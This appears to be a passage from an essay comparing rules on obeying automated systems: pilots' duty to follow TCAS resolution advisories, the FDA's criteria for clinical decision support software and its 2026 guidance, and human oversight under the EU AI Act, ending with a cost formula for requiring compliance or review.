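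In the text of its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* that it circulated in 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane". They must follow it even if a controller has told them to do something else, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must change course no more than the advisory requires, tell the controller as soon as they have time, and return to their cleared path when the conflict is over. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the European rule, has nearly the same wording.

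The main exceptions are warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground, which take precedence over TCAS because those dangers are more urgent. An aircraft near its maximum altitude may also be unable to climb as instructed. FlightGlobal reported safety advice that pilots in this situation should climb at least a little and not descend. ICAO adds that nothing in the procedures stops pilots from using "their best judgement and full authority" to avoid a collision. Pilots must therefore follow a resolution advisory unless they decide that an exception applies.

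Pilots used to have more discretion over whether to follow TCAS. Six weeks after the Überlingen collision, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority issued *Flight Operations Department Communication 19/2002* (2002) to remind airlines of the existing advice. TCAS advisories already took priority over controllers' instructions, but pilots could disregard an advisory if they had identified the other aircraft by eye and decided they didn't need to change their path. The authority pointed out that the advice used "should" instead of "shall" to leave captains some discretion in the rare cases where following TCAS might make matters worse.

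ICAO's 2003 text uses "shall" and makes no exception for pilots who can see the other aircraft. ICAO warns that what pilots see can mislead them, particularly at night. From November 2003, its amended standards also required airlines' operating manuals to cover collision-avoidance procedures and training (ICAO, 2003).

Some manuals still reflected the older view. EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned that crews might read these manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they could see. It said the duty to follow advisories applies in all weather, including good visibility. In the EUROCONTROL survey, the most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft. Britain's 2002 advice would have allowed at least some of these pilots to disregard the advisory.

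A TCAS traffic advisory reports another aircraft but doesn't direct the pilot to act. Pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, because TCAS measures bearing poorly and pilots can't easily judge from the display how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending. *ACAS II Bulletin* explains that they must keep following the controller's instructions until they receive a resolution advisory, which directs a manoeuvre and can override the controller.

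Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to alter the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller is also temporarily not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre. But under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the captain remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision.

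### Why aviation requires compliance

A pilot has very little time to check a resolution advisory, and asking the controller wouldn't help much. FlightGlobal reports that controllers' radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than TCAS, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The controller may not know about the advisory until the pilot mentions it.

Coordination between the two aircraft is a stronger reason to require compliance. Suppose each crew independently complies 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite of its instruction. The aircraft move apart only if both crews comply or neither does, which happens 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). In the other 18% they go the same way, even though each crew disobeys only 10% of the time. A pilot may have a good reason to make an exception, but she can't tell whether the other crew is making one too.

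According to Britain's 2002 advice, a pilot who ignores an advisory makes the other aircraft's TCAS less effective than it would be if her own aircraft had no TCAS. This is presumably because the other unit has already selected a direction that depends on her complying.

Requiring people to obey a system they can't check would be reckless if nobody else had checked it. An ICAO conference paper says that safety studies and operational experience had shown a significant benefit from the system, and that failure to follow advisories seriously reduced that benefit. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism requires this kind of outside evidence. Such evidence justifies following advisories in general, though any one can still be wrong, as the false alerts near Washington showed.

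### The US criteria for medical software

Medical software has to meet different requirements in the United States depending on whether it counts as a medical device. If it does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it, and may have to authorise it before the maker can sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet all four criteria:

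1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

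The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. For example, software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because those readings are a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result is medical information.

Under the third criterion, software may influence a professional's decision but must not be "intended to replace or direct" her judgement. It may give a ranked list of treatments, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". This rule differs from the distinction between reports and directives used so far, because it allows a ranked list of actions but excludes a specific diagnosis, which names no action. Software that advises patients or their carers also fails the criterion, since the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

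The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by disclosing whom the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing or unexpected. These disclosures help a clinician check inputs, inference and some of the context. The FDA doesn't specifically ask makers to disclose how the software weighs one harm against another, although that could be part of the "logic or methods" it mentions.

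A list of options can fail the fourth criterion too. The FDA gives the example of a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The program is a device because clinicians can't read the full studies or see which ones most closely match their patient.

The criteria require software to let clinicians review a recommendation, but they don't require anyone to review it, so a clinician may not. In most of the experiments on transparency, showing people a system's reasoning did little to help them reject its wrong answers.

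### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single answer as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even when only one was suitable. The physicians in the sepsis experiment did no better with a shortlist than with one recommendation, so it isn't obvious that longer lists would have protected patients.

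Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all four criteria. This means the FDA doesn't plan to enforce the requirements for devices. One of its examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

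The FDA still holds that specific outputs and directives fail the third criterion, so software that gives a single answer is still legally a device. The FDA has only said that it won't enforce its device requirements for some of this software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA could change its mind later.

The FDA is much stricter about urgent decisions. It says that software for a critical, time-sensitive task can't meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendations". It also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, because they can't adequately consider other information.

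When users don't have time to check a system themselves, both aviation and medicine have someone else check it beforehand. In aviation, the system is tested in advance and pilots must then follow it. The FDA keeps software for urgent decisions under its oversight as a device, but this doesn't require doctors to follow it.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate", and National Law Review adds that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option qualifies. If clinical guidelines recommend one drug, but a patient would accept a less effective one to avoid the recommended drug's side effects, a software maker could reasonably say that there is one appropriate option or that there are two.

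The time limits for predictions are also vague. The FDA would tolerate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Its example for lung transplants covers risks over 90 days and one year. Gonzalez and Newberger say it isn't clear which time frames would be acceptable, so the maker of a program that predicts risk over the next week can't be sure whether the FDA would tolerate it.

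The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a version that removed two references to urgent decisions. It called the change a minor correction. In the FDA's examples, software for urgent decisions still fails both the third and the fourth criterion. Those programs also give specific outputs or directives, so it isn't clear whether urgency alone would make software fail the third. Failing either criterion makes the software a device, so this rarely matters in practice. Gonzalez and Newberger also criticise the FDA for not seeking public comment on substantial changes, and question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

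### One sepsis tool in three wordings

Suppose a program uses a hospital patient's latest test results and occasional blood pressure readings to help doctors with suspected sepsis. It doesn't analyse images or continuous signals, so it meets the first two criteria. The maker could word its output in three ways:

| Output | Third criterion | Fourth criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk of sepsis: 20%" | Probably fails, as a specific diagnostic output | Fails, because the decision is urgent |
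| "Consider fluids, a vasopressor or more tests" | Probably meets it | Fails, because the decision is urgent |
| "Give 500 ml of fluids now" | Fails, as a treatment directive | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

All three versions are devices. The FDA gives a similar example, a program that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm. Even if fluids were the only appropriate treatment, the FDA's tolerance for single recommendations wouldn't apply, because it covers only software that meets the other criteria. The maker could still sell any version that satisfied the rules for devices, and doctors could still decline the advice.

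The wording would matter more if the decision weren't urgent. A program that lists fluid options for a stable patient, based on daily blood tests, could be exempt if doctors could review the basis for the options. The FDA would probably tolerate a score for the risk of sepsis in the year after a planned operation, because such a score resembles the transplant example.

A program's order to give a stable patient 500 ml of fluids would be harder to classify. The maker could change "give" to "consider giving" and argue that no other option is appropriate. But in the FDA's examples of software it tolerates, a professional makes the decision, so the new wording probably wouldn't be enough if the maker still expected doctors to follow the program without reviewing its advice.

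### Information and oversight under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system remains subject to regulation even if its recommendations are easy to review. Article 13 requires makers to design the system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The makers must also provide instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and the data it needs.

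Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that give information or recommendations.

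For most systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but doesn't require them to check every output. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as sorting emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including those on medical devices.

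### When to require compliance or review

One way to decide whether to require compliance is to compare the errors that people introduce when they refuse a system's directives with the errors they catch. Let *a* be the share of directives that are right, *w* the share of right directives that people reject, and *c* the share of wrong ones that they reject. Let *R* be the harm from rejecting a right directive and *F* the harm from following a wrong one. Requiring compliance does less harm if

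*a* × *w* × *R* > (1 − *a*) × *c* × *F*.

Suppose 95 of 100 directives are right, and people reject 10% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Their refusals then introduce 9.5 errors and prevent two. A rule that requires compliance is therefore better than one that allows refusal, unless following a wrong directive is more than 4.75 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

TCAS meets this condition fairly easily. Pilots have little chance of catching a wrong advisory, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. Rejecting a correct advisory, however, can cause a collision and can also counteract the other crew's manoeuvre. The rule also allows for dangers TCAS may not take into account, such as a stall, because the aircraft has separate warnings for them.

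A lack of time doesn't by itself justify requiring people to follow a system. Patriot's operators also had only seconds, but following a wrong classification could kill a friendly crew. A doctor treating sepsis may have to act quickly too, but she may know that her patient has a failing heart when that isn't in the program's data. If she refuses to follow the program, she also doesn't disrupt a plan that another doctor is following at the same moment. It seems better to require testing of such a program in advance and leave her free to override it.

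The people affected also need to agree on what counts as harm. Everyone on both aircraft wants to avoid a collision, but patients differ in how much discomfort they would accept for a chance of living longer. If doctors had to follow a treatment program, its designers would make that choice for every patient.

Mandatory review makes most sense when the reviewer has enough time, has information the system lacks, and can reject its output without being punished. Even then, requiring people to check doesn't guarantee that they will do it properly. Neither an order to verify nor a second person made a significant difference to Skitka's students. The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification may work better because the two people must check separately, but they will add little if both see only the same blurred photograph and the system's suggested name.
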